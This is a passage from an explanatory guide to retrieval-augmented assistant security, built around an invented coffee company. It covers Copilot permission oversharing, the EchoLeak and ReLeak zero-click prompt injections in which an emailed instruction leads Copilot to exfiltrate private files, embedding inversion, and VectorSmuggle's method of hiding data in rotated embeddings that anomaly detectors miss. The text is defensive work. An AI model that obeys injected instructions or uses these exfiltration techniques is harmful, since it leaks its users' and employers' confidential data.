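Eric therefore recommends treating a withdrawal as complete only after several steps. The company marks the source version as withdrawn and everything made from it as invalid. It then rebuilds the index, or builds a new one alongside and switches over all at once, so that no customer's search runs on a half-finished index. Afterwards somebody asks a fixed set of questions, including the one from the complaint, and confirms that the old chunks are no longer retrieved. Checking the retrieved texts is safer than checking the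 answer, because a model may answer correctly even with the false chunk in its context.

Caches need the same treatment, because an assistant that stores answers to common questions may keep promising 90 days without searching the knowledge base. Restoring the database from a backup after an unrelated fault can also bring the false text back months later. To prevent this, the company can keep a list of withdrawn versions outside the backup and have the loading program apply it after every restoration, before the assistant goes back online.

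## Microsoft 365 Copilot: whose permissions retrieval uses

Withdrawing a false policy removes it for everybody, but other documents have to stay in the store even though only some users may read them. The coffee company's memo that lets managers allow 90 days for a return is one example. This problem arises on a large scale in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and Microsoft's other office programs. It answers questions from an organisation's emails, chats and files.

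### How Copilot limits a search

Microsoft builds one index of the text files an organisation keeps in SharePoint, its file-sharing system. A clerk and the finance director search the same index but get different results. When either types a question, Copilot searches for relevant material through Microsoft Graph, the service that gives programs access to the organisation's data. It adds what it finds to the question and sends both to the language model.

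According to Microsoft, Copilot's "data access is always scoped to the signed-in user's permissions." Copilot can therefore use a file if the person asking has at least permission to view it.

### Files shared more widely than anyone remembers

This design means Copilot can reveal a file's contents to anyone with permission to open the file. Suppose the coffee company's HR manager saved a salary plan in a shared folder in 2021 and let all staff open the folder, but nobody noticed the plan. In 2026 a clerk asks Copilot, "What will I earn next year?" Copilot's index matches meanings as well as exact words, so the clerk doesn't have to guess the file's name. Because the clerk has permission to open the plan, Copilot uses it to answer and reveals everyone's salary.

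*A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published in Fortune, reports that a comedy sketch made this danger widely known. In the sketch, an employee asks Copilot for help with her performance goals and learns from a restructuring plan that her job may end in February. Although the sketch is fictional, Michael Bargury, technology chief of the AI security company Zenity, says he has seen many cases of agents revealing important information to the wrong employees. He explains in People Matters' *Microsoft Copilot could expose confidential layoff plans to employees* that companies relied on inconvenience to deter curious people, but "agents don't get frustrated or tired".

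Bargury gave no count of these cases, but over-broad sharing seems to be common. Infosecurity Magazine's *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* describes a September 2026 survey of 327 IT and security managers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Only 43% said they had thoroughly reviewed permissions before introducing an AI tool such as Copilot. In 41% of the organisations, all staff could open some SharePoint sites without restriction, and 33% had files shared with "Everyone". Although 83% said they knew exactly who could access sensitive data, only 4% could produce a complete access report within an hour. These figures are only a rough guide, because the managers were describing their own organisations and Syskit, which ran the survey, sells tools for managing these permissions.

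Microsoft advises administrators to look for overshared files, close unused sites and make sure every site has an owner. Administrators can also remove a payroll site from Copilot's index, but this removes it from ordinary search too, so HR staff could no longer find its files by searching. It doesn't change who can open the site. Sharing a single file through a company-wide link is less risky than opening a whole folder to the company, because the file becomes searchable only for people who have followed the link.

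Bargury compares keeping sensitive data away from agents to a game of Whac-a-Mole and recommends detecting misuse and reacting quickly. This is sensible as a second protection, but an alert about the salary plan arrives after the clerk has read it. A small company can start by correcting the permissions on the few folders that would do the most harm if exposed, such as those for pay, redundancies and legal disputes.

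### Emails that Copilot was supposed to skip

An organisation can label an email confidential and set a policy that stops Copilot from processing it, but these controls can fail because of a software fault. In January 2026, Copilot Chat was summarising such emails if they were in the user's Sent Items or Drafts folder. The problem came to light on 21 January, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Copilot bug saw AI snoop on confidential emails*. Microsoft blamed an error in its code and began releasing a fix in early February, but it didn't disclose how many users or organisations were affected, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Summarized Confidential Emails Despite DLP Policies*.

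Microsoft told both publications that the fault "did not provide anyone access to information they weren't already authorized to see". This fairly describes the users' permissions, since they had written the emails themselves, but their employers' restriction on Copilot failed. That failure matters because a user might paste the summary into an unlabelled document and share it. Text in Copilot's context is also exposed to any injected instruction that arrives with it.

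An administrator could check for this kind of fault by putting a different made-up phrase in a labelled email in each mail folder and asking Copilot about the phrases every week. Testing only the inbox would have missed the January fault.

### EchoLeak: an outsider's email alongside private files

In 2025 researchers at Aim Security found a flaw in Copilot that they named EchoLeak. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains that the attacker only had to email an employee, who didn't need to open the email or click a link. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question, Copilot could retrieve the email together with private material. Instructions in the email then led the model to put some of that material into its reply in a form that made the employee's browser send it to the attacker.

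Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers and said it knew of no attack on customers. The official record, reproduced in INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), classifies EchoLeak as command injection, the same family as the flaw that let attackers into Nx's build server. Nx could fix its flaw completely, but prompt injection has no equally reliable fix.

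Every permission check in EchoLeak worked correctly, because the employee was entitled to read both the email and the private files. The leak arose when the model processed them together, which let the outsider use Copilot as a confused deputy. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation", in which instructions from an untrusted source make a model use trusted data without the user's consent.

One protection is to keep outsiders' emails out of any context that includes confidential files. But an employee may want Copilot to compare a customer's complaint with internal repair records, which requires both. For such tasks, the system can prevent the reply from contacting outside servers. Microsoft had such restrictions and a filter for injected instructions, but Ravia's team bypassed both.

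The same team, now part of Cato Networks, published three more Copilot flaws on 3 December 2026 under the name ReLeak. Infosecurity Magazine's *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that each flaw used a different route to send data out, and again the victim only had to make a normal request to Copilot. Microsoft had patched one in September and the other two in November, and Cato knew of no affected customers. These results suggest that blocking routes one at a time is slow. Customers also cannot see some routes. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* explains that in a similar 2025 flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, the data could leave directly from the research service, so a company monitoring its own computers and network might have recorded nothing.

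### Permission first, then ranking

Users already had permission to open the salary plan, the labelled emails and the files exposed by EchoLeak, so Copilot's permission filter worked each time. A company that builds its own RAG system has to create that filter itself, and it's easy to get wrong.

Eric (2026), in *向量資料庫與 Embedding 的安全議題*, the next article in the series that included the withdrawn refund policy, gives a safe order for the steps:

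1. The server verifies who is asking.
2. It works out from that identity which tenant the person belongs to and what they may read.
3. It adds those limits to the search as a compulsory condition.
4. The database ranks only the eligible chunks and returns the top k.
5. The server logs which chunks it selected and passes them to the model.

The user's browser mustn't supply the tenant's name, because the user could change it. A label on each chunk has no effect unless every search uses it. Steps 3 and 4 can run in a single database request, provided ineligible chunks never enter the ranking.

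Eric tested this with two invented tenants, Alpha and Beta. An Alpha customer asks how many days they have to request a refund, and the system returns one chunk. The correct answer is 30 days. Eric wrote Beta's policy and an unapproved Alpha text to closely resemble the question.

| Texts in the store | Filter | Chunk returned | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha's correct policy and Beta's policy | None | Beta's policy, 365 days | 0.805 |
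| Alpha's correct policy and Beta's policy | Alpha only | Alpha's correct policy, 30 days | 0.716 |
| Alpha's correct policy and the unapproved text | Alpha only | Alpha's unapproved text, 180 days | 0.783 |

Without a filter, Alpha's customer receives another company's policy, which is both a leak and a wrong answer. The filter excludes Beta's policy despite its higher score. The 180-day text still passes the filter because it carries Alpha's label, and it ranks above the correct policy because it matches the question better.

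A minimum score of 0.75 would make things worse, because the system would discard the correct policy and keep the other two. The test used only three documents, which is too few to estimate how often such errors happen.

### What goes wrong when the filter comes last

Some systems search the whole store first and then remove whatever the user isn't allowed to read. This keeps forbidden text away from the model, but it can leave very little behind. Suppose the search returns five chunks and a clerk may read one chunk in ten. If readable chunks are spread evenly through the results, the clerk will get half a chunk on average, and the chance of getting none is

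$$0.9^5\approx 0.59$$

or 59%. The system could retrieve 50 chunks instead, which would leave five on average. But it would still end up with fewer than five about 43% of the time.

Missing results can reveal that hidden documents exist. If the clerk's questions normally bring up five sources but a question about redundancies in the repair department brings up one, the clerk can guess that the system has hidden something. They might then work out which department the documents concern by asking about others and comparing the counts. When the filter comes first, hidden documents take up no places in the results, so the clerk gets five weaker matches whether or not a redundancy plan exists. Eric warns that response times and gaps in the scores can also reveal hidden documents, so a system should avoid showing scores to users who don't need them.

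### Keeping copied permissions up to date

A vector database usually doesn't record who may open the original file, so the loading program has to copy the file's permissions to every chunk made from it. A repair manual might be split into 200 chunks. If the program misses one, the assistant may show that chunk to someone who isn't allowed to open the manual, even while withholding the rest.

Copied permissions also go out of date. Suppose Ana removes a contractor from the finance folder at 9 am, and the loading program next updates permissions at 2 am. The contractor loses access to the folder immediately, but the assistant can still give them text from it for 17 hours. Microsoft says it indexes new documents on shared SharePoint sites daily and changes to indexed documents immediately, but those times apply to the documents' contents. A company building its own system therefore needs a separate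 time limit for removing withdrawn permissions from its copy.

Labeling chunks with groups instead of people helps. If a chunk is labeled "finance staff" and the server looks up the group's members for each question, removing the contractor from the group takes effect with the next question. The loading program then has to update chunks only when a document's list of permitted groups changes.

For sensitive documents, the server can also check permissions for the few selected chunks in the original file system before it gives them to the model. This check also filters after the search, but it will seldom remove many chunks because the copied permissions have already excluded most forbidden ones. If the server can't reach the file system, it should withhold the text.

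Saved answers need permissions too. If the assistant answers a manager's question from the managers' memo, then reuses that answer when a clerk asks the same thing, it leaks the memo's contents without searching the store. The simplest solution is to reuse an answer only among people with the same permissions. Chat histories are harder to deal with. Microsoft keeps users' exchanges with Copilot, so someone who loses access to a file can presumably still read earlier answers based on it.

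### One index or several

Filtering before ranking is simple when the database compares the question with every eligible chunk. It is harder with an HNSW index, because most of the links that the search follows may lead to chunks the user isn't allowed to read. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026), in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing*, estimate how much wider the search must be:

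$$\lambda=\left\lceil\frac{\text{chunks in the index}}{\text{chunks in the index that the role may read}}\right\rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. If the index holds a million chunks and finance staff are allowed to read 50,000 of them, λ is 20. A search that normally keeps 100 candidates would have to keep 2,000 to find the permitted chunks as reliably.

Building a separate index for each role avoids this but duplicates the chunks that roles share. Suppose the coffee company has 10,000 chunks. Support, finance and managers can all read 6,000 of them, while 1,000 are only for support, 1,000 only for finance and 2,000 only for managers. The three indexes would hold 7,000, 7,000 and 8,000 chunks, a total of 22,000, or 2.2 times the original storage. Anyone with two roles would need to search two indexes and merge the results, or have another index.

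Han and colleagues instead divide the store into blocks, each containing chunks that exactly the same roles may read. The coffee company would have four blocks and no duplicates, and the system would search two of them to answer a support clerk's question. But ten roles can form up to 1,023 combinations, and searching many tiny blocks is slow. Their method, VEDA, therefore merges some blocks and copies others, within a storage limit set by the company. It first searches the blocks in which the user may read every chunk. In a block that also contains chunks the user may not read, it widens the search only if the block might contain something better than the results it already has.

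In tests on three datasets with various storage limits, VEDA was 2.2 to 5.6 times as fast as SIEVE and 8.7 to 42.6 times as fast as HoneyBee, both methods from 2025. SIEVE builds extra indexes for the filters where they would have helped past searches most, while HoneyBee divides the store into partitions, using more storage to gain speed. A simpler version of VEDA, EffVEDA, kept most of VEDA's speed advantage. On a store of a million embeddings, EffVEDA planned the blocks in 2 to 4 seconds, compared with 77 to 1,339 seconds for VEDA.

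These speeds apply when each user has one role and questions are equally likely to come from any role. When a user could read most of the store, a single filtered index was faster. Blocks also make permission changes easier, because removing a role's chunks from one large HNSW index can break the links that the search depends on and force a complete rebuild.

The coffee company doesn't need any of this yet. Its document store is far smaller than the ones in the topic-poisoning tests, where comparing a question with every text still took only a fraction of a second, so it can filter first and then check every eligible chunk. If it sells the assistant to other shops, a separate index for each shop would be worthwhile, because a programmer who forgot the filter in one search would not expose every shop's data. There would be little duplication, since shops share few documents.

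### Permissions in a graph

Some RAG systems store knowledge as a graph, which records people, products and other things as nodes and the relationships between them as links. To answer a question, the system finds a starting node and follows links to related ones. Xu and colleagues describe attacks that extract private information from a graph by exploring neighbouring nodes.

The program therefore has to check permission for every node before reading it, not only at the start. Otherwise, a customer who is allowed to look up their coffee machine could follow links from the machine to its pump, then to the pump's supplier, and then to a confidential price negotiation. The program also has to check every link, because a relationship can be secret even when both ends are public. For example, a planned merger between two well-known companies may be confidential.

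The program also shouldn't pass through a forbidden node to reach a permitted one, since the connection could reveal information about the forbidden node. The number of checks grows quickly with each step. If every node links to ten new nodes, following links for two steps means checking 110 nodes and 110 links.

Some graph systems also write summaries of groups of nodes in advance. A summary based on one confidential node and 30 public ones may reveal the confidential one, so only people allowed to read all 31 should receive it. The company could prepare a second summary from the public nodes alone.

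### Assistants that run under one powerful account

Copilot searches with the permissions of the person asking. Giving an assistant its own account that can read everything is easier, but any user can then reach the whole store through it unless the server applies that user's permissions to each request. In Syskit's survey, 9% of organisations let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. If the finance director sets up such an agent for the whole company, a clerk who uses it searches with the director's permissions.

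The assistant should pass the verified user's identity to every system it searches, and each system should apply that user's permissions. The coffee company's customers have no accounts in the document store, so the server can assign them a "customer" role that allows reading only public manuals and policies. A job with no user, such as a weekly report on common faults, needs its own account with access to repair notes and reviews but not to salaries.

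### Telling the model to keep secrets

If the system retrieves everything and the model is instructed, "Don't reveal managers' memos to customers," the model has to apply that rule correctly every time, even when an injected instruction contradicts the rule.

Klisura, Khoury and colleagues (2025), in *Role-Conditioned Refusals*, tested how well models apply such rules to databases. They gave a model a question, the structure of a database and the permissions of the person asking. The model had to write a database query if the person was allowed the answer and refuse if not. In a second design, one model wrote the query and another checked it against the permissions. On one of the two datasets, without worked examples in the prompt, the models let through these shares of the forbidden requests:

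| Model | One model decides | Another model checks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1, 14-billion-parameter version | 8% | 13% |
| Llama 3.1, 8-billion-parameter version | 42% | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 16% |

A separate check reduced errors for three of the four models. With the check, DeepSeek-R1 let through more forbidden requests but refused fewer permitted ones. Longer and more complicated permissions made all the designs less reliable.

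These are small models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would probably do much better. But the researchers produced the correct answers with an ordinary program that compared the tables and columns in each query with the person's permissions. A company can run the same kind of program, or use the database's own permissions, instead of having a model reason about the rules.

The risk is different in RAG because the secret text may already be in the context. *PERMIT* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to control what a model does with such text by adjusting the model's activations according to the user's permissions. The paper tests this on two small models, using medical records and four roles with four permission levels each. The method reduced leaks to between 0% and 2.5% of test cases. At 2.5%, an assistant that answered 1,000 similar questions a day would leak something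 25 times a day. A correct filter prevents these leaks because the model never receives the text.

PERMIT could still help when a chunk contains both permitted and forbidden facts, such as a repair note that includes a customer's phone number. But like RevPRAG, it doesn't suit a company that rents its model. The coffee company could instead remove the phone numbers before indexing the notes, or store the numbers separately with stricter permissions.

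### Permission to write

A read filter did nothing about Alpha's 180-day text, because Alpha's customers were entitled to read Alpha's documents. The company has to decide separately who can add, change and delete texts. These permissions might suit the coffee company:

| Person or program | May read | May write |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | Public manuals and policies | Reviews, in their own collection |
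| Support staff | Public documents and repair notes | Repair notes |
| Ben | All policies | Policies |
| Loading program | Documents that have passed approval | The index |
| Assistant | Whatever the person asking may read | Nothing |

Support staff need to read the refund policy but not edit it, so it shouldn't be in a shared folder that gives edit access by default. The assistant's credential should be read-only, so that an injected instruction can't make the assistant save false text for the next person. The assistant shouldn't have access to the loading program's credential. Most staff shouldn't have direct access to the vector database, since its embeddings can reveal much of the original text.

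Choosing who may read a document is also a powerful permission. Suppose the two-tenant system let uploaders set a text's tenant label. A Beta employee could label a false policy as Alpha's, and the filter would let it through to Alpha's customers. The server should set the label from the uploader's verified identity. Within one company, an employee who can share a file with everyone can also put it into everyone's search results, so it may be worth requiring approval to share a text that widely, even if writing it required none.

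Email is the hardest source to restrict because anyone who knows an employee's address can add text to their mailbox, and requiring approval for every message would make email useless. A company can instead have the assistant leave out messages from unknown senders unless the user asks about email. It can also record each message's origin so that the program assembling the context can avoid combining outsiders' text with confidential files.

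## VectorSmuggle: what stored embeddings reveal and can hide

Permission filters work only when people reach documents through the assistant, so someone who copies the vector database bypasses them. The copy often includes the chunks' text, because many systems store it next to the embeddings. Even without the stored text, an attacker can often recover it from the embeddings, which researchers call embedding inversion. This can expose the documents of some companies that keep the text on their own systems and send only the embeddings to a hosting service, assuming that embeddings reveal nothing.

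### From numbers back to text

Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, treated inversion as repeated guessing. Their attacker has a stolen embedding $e$ and can send texts to the embedding model that produced it, as any customer of a commercial model can. The attacker looks for the text whose embedding is most similar to the stolen one:

$$\hat{x}=\arg\max_{x}\ \cos(\phi(x),e)$$

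Here $\phi(x)$ is the embedding of a text $x$. Nobody can try every possible text, so the researchers' method, Vec2Text, improves one guess at a time:

1. A trained language model writes a first guess from the stolen embedding.
2. The attacker embeds that guess.
3. Another trained model receives the guess, both embeddings and the difference between them, and writes a corrected guess.
4. The attacker repeats steps 2 and 3, for up to 50 rounds in the main tests.

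Suppose the stolen embedding came from the coffee company's memo letting managers allow 90 days for returns if a customer threatens to leave. The first guess might be about managers granting staff 90 days' leave. Its embedding would be close to the stolen one, but too near those of texts about holidays. The difference between the two embeddings would steer the next guess towards customers and returns.

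Vec2Text's first guess was almost never exactly right. After 50 rounds, keeping several candidate guesses at each, it recovered 92% of short Wikipedia passages word for word. It did much worse on longer texts. On hospital notes cut to 32 tokens, with invented names replacing the removed ones, it recovered only 26% of the notes exactly but 89% of the full names.

Those embedding models are now old. Elaasar and Lopes (2026), in *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, trained Vec2Text on newer ones, including OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, and tested 800 texts of each kind. The last three rows are theirs:

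| Embedding model | Texts | Length | Recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | Wikipedia passages | 32 tokens | 92.0% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | About 32 tokens | 60.9% |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Web passages | About 81 tokens | 8.0% |
| text-embedding-3-small | Health-related instructions | 60–80 characters | 47.4% |
| text-embedding-3-small | General instructions | 60–80 characters | 24.5% |
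| text-embedding-3-small | Code snippets | 60–80 characters | 9.8% |

The lower figures don't mean that newer embeddings are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five rounds and followed a single guess. With those settings, and training texts from a different source, they recovered 9% of Wikipedia passages from GTR-base, the model that had yielded 92% in 2023. An attacker who used more rounds and followed more guesses would probably recover more from text-embedding-3-small too. On the other hand, many of the health texts follow patterns such as "What are the symptoms of...", which a language model may be able to complete without the embedding. The study had no test without embeddings to show how much this helped.

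Most of the coffee company's chunks are paragraphs, so a thief would seldom recover one exactly, but an approximate version is usually enough. The 2023 reconstructions still contained most of the right words at 81 tokens. Numbers may be harder to recover. In the tests on tax guides, changing a dollar amount barely changed a passage's embedding, so the embedding contains little information about the amount. A thief might learn that managers give angry customers extra time for returns but get the number of days wrong. Elaasar and Lopes didn't measure how often reconstructions preserve numbers.

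### Inversion without the original model

Training Vec2Text requires millions of texts paired with their embeddings, but an attacker can make these pairs from public texts. At 2023 prices, embedding five million passages of 70 tokens each cost $35.

Later attacks need less data, training or access to the embedding model. *ALGEN* (2025) works with a few leaked samples, whereas earlier methods used 100,000 or more. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov, 2025) doesn't require training a new model for each kind of embedding, but the attacker still has to query the embedding model. *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) avoids those queries but needs a leaked set of texts with their embeddings.

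Keeping the embedding model's name secret doesn't help much either. In *Embedding Inference Attack*, Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026) identified a search system's model from a list of candidates, using only the documents the system returned. They sent it unusual queries, such as random letters, and compared the results with each candidate's. This works when the attacker has the same documents, as with a store of public manuals.

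*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for an attacker who has only the stolen embeddings. It translates them into the embedding space of a model the attacker does have. Vec2vec has no correct translations to learn from, so it is trained to make translated embeddings hard to tell from real ones, keep similar texts similar, and return roughly the original embedding after translating there and back. This works because different models arrange texts in similar patterns, even though the numbers in their embeddings differ.

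The researchers then inverted translated embeddings of 50 emails from the failed energy company Enron. For some pairs of models, a language model judged that up to 80% of the reconstructions revealed something about the original email. The reconstructions were rough. For example, an email to John about trades for 1 March came back as "future transactions may await John G".

vec2vec also needs a large haul. For one pair of models, 50,000 stolen embeddings were enough to match 81% of translations to the right text, but 10,000 matched only 1%. A small shop's database may be too small for this attack, but that is little comfort if the shop uses a popular embedding model that the attacker can query.

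A company should therefore classify any copy of a vector database as highly as the most sensitive text that went into it. This includes backups, developers' test copies and logs that record embeddings. If a customer asks the company to erase a complaint, it has to delete the embedding along with the text.

### Learning about documents by asking questions

An attacker can also learn about the store without copying anything. *SoK* (Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues, 2026), a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, describes two such attacks. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular text or record is in the knowledge base. In data extraction, the attacker tries to reconstruct the contents from the system's answers.

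Suppose the coffee company lets its assistant search repair notes that include customers' names, and a stranger asks what was wrong with Maria Silva's machine. A detailed answer would reveal what the note says, which is extraction. If the assistant says that it can't discuss her repair, but that it has no record of an invented name, the stranger learns that she is a customer. That hardly matters for a coffee company, but revealing that someone is a clinic's patient could matter a great deal.

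| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding inversion | A copy of the embeddings | The approximate text |
| Membership inference | Access to the assistant and a text or name to test | Whether it is in the store |
| Extraction through answers | Access to the assistant | Text that the assistant can retrieve |

Encrypting the database doesn't prevent either attack made through the assistant, because the assistant needs the unencrypted chunks to answer. The permission filter limits both attacks to texts the person asking may read. To reduce the remaining risk, the assistant should give the same reply whether a record is missing or forbidden, and the company can cap how many questions one customer may ask. Bodea and colleagues found that few papers on leakage specify which kind they protect against, so a company shouldn't assume that a product sold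 for "RAG privacy" covers all three kinds.

### Hiding data inside embeddings

An insider could also use the database to carry information out. Wanger (2026), in *VectorSmuggle*, imagines an engineer who can write to the document-loading pipeline and read the database's backups. The company's monitoring software scans outgoing documents but can't interpret embeddings. The engineer encodes a message in slight changes to the embeddings and later recovers it from a backup.

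An engineer who can read the backups could often just take the stored text or invert the embeddings. Wanger answers that a full copy is conspicuous, while small changes look like normal business. That is a fair answer if the insider wants a few specific documents that aren't in the store, but it makes the scenario narrower than the paper's title suggests.

The main test used OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large on 68 chunks of invented payroll data and similar documents. Wanger trained two standard anomaly detectors, Isolation Forest and One-Class SVM, on 27 clean embeddings and tested them on the other 41, both before and after alteration. A score is the chance that the detector finds a random altered embedding more suspicious than a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect:

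| Alteration | Isolation Forest | One-Class SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Very slight random noise | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Slight random noise | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Same offset added to every embedding | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Change of length (scaling) | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Small rotation | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The detectors caught the offset and all but the weakest noise. They missed scaling, although the paper's introduction lists it among the alterations they catch and Help Net Security's *Vector embedding security gap exposes enterprise AI pipelines* repeats this claim. A score below 0.5 means the detectors rated the altered embeddings as more normal than the clean ones. Many embedding models produce vectors that all have the same magnitude, so a program can catch scaling in those by checking each vector's magnitude.

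The small rotation also went undetected on four open models and on two larger collections, one of 16,763 medical chunks and one of 10,002 chunks from the question site Quora. It didn't harm search when Wanger tested it with reworded questions, as the right chunk came first 82.8% of the time both before and after the rotation.

### Why a rotation is hard to see

To rotate an embedding, a program multiplies it by an orthogonal matrix $R$, meaning one for which $R^{\top}R=I$, where $I$ is the matrix that changes nothing. If the program rotates two embeddings $u$ and $v$ by the same matrix, their dot product stays the same:

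$$(Ru)\cdot(Rv)=u^{\top}R^{\top}Rv=u^{\top}v=u\cdot v$$

With $u=v$, the equation shows that lengths stay the same too, and so does every cosine similarity.

In the returns example, last year's policy was at (4, 3) and the managers' memo was at (7, 24). Their dot product is 28 + 72 = 100, and dividing by their lengths, 5 and 25, gives a similarity of 0.8. Rotating both by a quarter turn moves them to (−3, 4) and (−24, 7). Their dot product is still 72 + 28 = 100 and their lengths are unchanged, so the similarity is still 0.8. A check that only compares stored embeddings with one another therefore can't detect a rotation applied to all of them, however large it is.

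Rotation can still be discovered in other ways. The customer's question, at (3, 4), had a similarity of 0.96 to last year's policy. If the stored embeddings are rotated but the question isn't, the similarity falls to 7/25, or 0.28, and search stops working properly. Real embeddings also cluster in some regions of the space and leave others empty, so a detector trained on clean embeddings can detect when a large rotation moves them into unusual regions.

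Wanger found this effect when hiding larger messages, which needed larger rotations. On the payroll embeddings, One-Class SVM scored about 0.6 with 64 bytes hidden in each embedding, roughly one line of text, but about 0.9 with 256 bytes and 1.00 with 512. On the medical chunks, where it had 6,705 clean embeddings to learn from, it scored 0.83 or more at 64 bytes. Help Net Security's report mentions a ceiling of 1,920 bytes per embedding, but at that size the altered embeddings no longer resemble the originals and the detector finds them all, so the ceiling isn't a useful measure of how much an insider could hide undetected.

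Even so, a line of text in each of 10,000 chunks adds up to 640 kilobytes, enough for a customer list. An attacker who knows the detector can also choose alterations that it rates as normal. Wanger did this with both detectors but didn't test whether those alterations could also carry a message.

A more direct check is to re-embed some of the source chunks and compare the results with the stored embeddings. This catches a rotation because it doesn't depend on how the embeddings relate to one another. The company needs the original text and the same version of the embedding model. If the supplier returns slightly different embeddings for the same text, the company also has to allow for small differences, which could hide a very small message.

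### What VectorPin can and cannot verify

Wanger's proposed defence, VectorPin, signs each embedding as soon as the model produces it. The signed record contains a hash of the source text, a hash of the embedding, the model's name and the time. Before using a chunk, the retrieval program hashes the stored embedding and compares the result with the record. This comparison detects rotation as easily as added noise. None of the seven vector database products Wanger surveyed had such a check built in.

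Like RAGShield's document signatures, VectorPin accepts a policy that was already false when the model embedded it, and anything signed with a stolen key. It also accepts a valid record that an attacker has copied to another collection with its text and embedding, unless the signed part names the record and its collection.

The engineer in Wanger's threat model can already write to the loading pipeline. If that access lets them alter an embedding before it is signed, the altered version will get a valid signature. VectorPin therefore helps only if the embedding and signing happen in a service that this engineer can't change.

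Some databases save space by keeping only a compressed approximation of each embedding, which won't match the signed hash even if nobody has tampered with it. To verify signatures, the company would have to keep the originals too. VectorPin also doesn't keep embeddings secret, since anyone who copies them can invert a signed embedding as easily as an unsigned one.

### Keeping people out of the database

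The ordinary protections matter most against copying. If a vector database accepts connections from the internet without a credential, a stranger who finds its address can download everything and may be able to add texts. The coffee company should require a credential for every connection and accept connections only from the assistant's retrieval program and the loading program. It should then try to connect from a computer outside the company, because a firewall rule that looks right may not be active. FAISS, a popular search library, has no login, so the program that uses it has to provide one.

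Encryption at rest makes the database's files unreadable without a key. It protects the data on a stolen disk, and on a stolen backup if the key is kept somewhere else. It would also stop the engineer in VectorSmuggle from reading the backups, if the engineer doesn't have the key. It doesn't stop someone who logs in with a leaked credential, because the running database decrypts whatever that person requests.

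In 2023, Morris and colleagues found that adding a small amount of noise to embeddings cut their reconstruction score to 13% of its former level, while search quality fell by only about 2%. But their attack didn't try to deal with the noise. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (2026) describes an attacker who first trains a network to remove it, so a company shouldn't rely on the earlier result.

### Searching without showing the embeddings

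A company may want a hosting service to search its embeddings without being able to read them. The company's own server can rotate every embedding by a secret matrix before uploading it, and rotate the embedding of each question the same way. Rotation preserves the similarities between embeddings, so the service can still find the right chunks.

Giving each group of users a different secret matrix also separates their searches, because a question rotated with one group's matrix has almost no similarity to documents rotated with another's. In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested four protections: two published systems that separate groups by such transformations, a combination of the two, and an encryption method that preserves distance comparisons. Without protection, every search returned at least one forbidden document, and about 86% of the retrieved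 chunks were forbidden. With each of the four protections, no search returned any forbidden documents.

The same protections did much less to hide the embeddings. When Nouyep and colleagues gave an attacker 200 to 400 original embeddings paired with their transformed versions, the attacker could undo the transformation well enough to reproduce at least eight of the top ten search results.

In two dimensions, a single pair reveals the secret rotation. If (3, 4) has become (−4, 3), the rotation is a quarter turn, and the attacker can reverse it for every other embedding. With embeddings of 384 numbers, the attacker needs more pairs, but not always 384, because real embeddings vary mostly along fewer directions. Moving to a model with 1,024 numbers didn't make the attack noticeably harder. Some of the systems added noise or bent the space slightly, which made the recovered embeddings less accurate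 but barely changed how many pairs the attacker needed.

Nouyep and colleagues recovered embeddings but didn't reconstruct any text from them. An attacker could then try inversion, with less success where the recovered embeddings are inexact. The attack also assumes that a user works with the database provider to get pairs from a group the user doesn't belong to, which neither would have alone. But the provider needed no pairs to sort the documents by group almost perfectly, because each group's transformation leaves its embeddings in a different part of the space. The same sorting failed on the unprotected embeddings. If the coffee company hosted several shops' documents this way, the provider could tell which documents belonged to the same shop and how many each shop had.

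A company that needs to keep embeddings secret from its provider may be better served by stronger cryptographic search methods, though these usually make searches slower. If it stays with secret rotations, it can make pairs of original and rotated embeddings harder to collect. Public repair manuals are a likely source of pairs, since anyone can embed the text, and a provider that sees when each manual arrives may be able to match it to its rotated version. Manuals and managers' memos should therefore have different matrices. Changing the matrices regularly also helps, but only for later uploads, because a provider that kept the old copies can still attack them with the old pairs.

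## NIST's draft AI controls and other official guidance

The coffee company's team could spend years on the protections described so far, so it needs a way to choose among them and justify its choices to customers. Governments and standards bodies publish guidance for this. One of the most detailed plans comes from NIST, which is adapting SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security measures, to AI.

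### Controls and overlays

Each measure in the catalogue, called a control, has a number, a requirement and a discussion of how to apply it. Some controls leave a blank for the organisation to fill in, such as how often to scan for vulnerabilities. Because the catalogue has more than a thousand entries, NIST publishes baselines, which are ready-made selections of controls for systems where a failure would do low, moderate or high harm.

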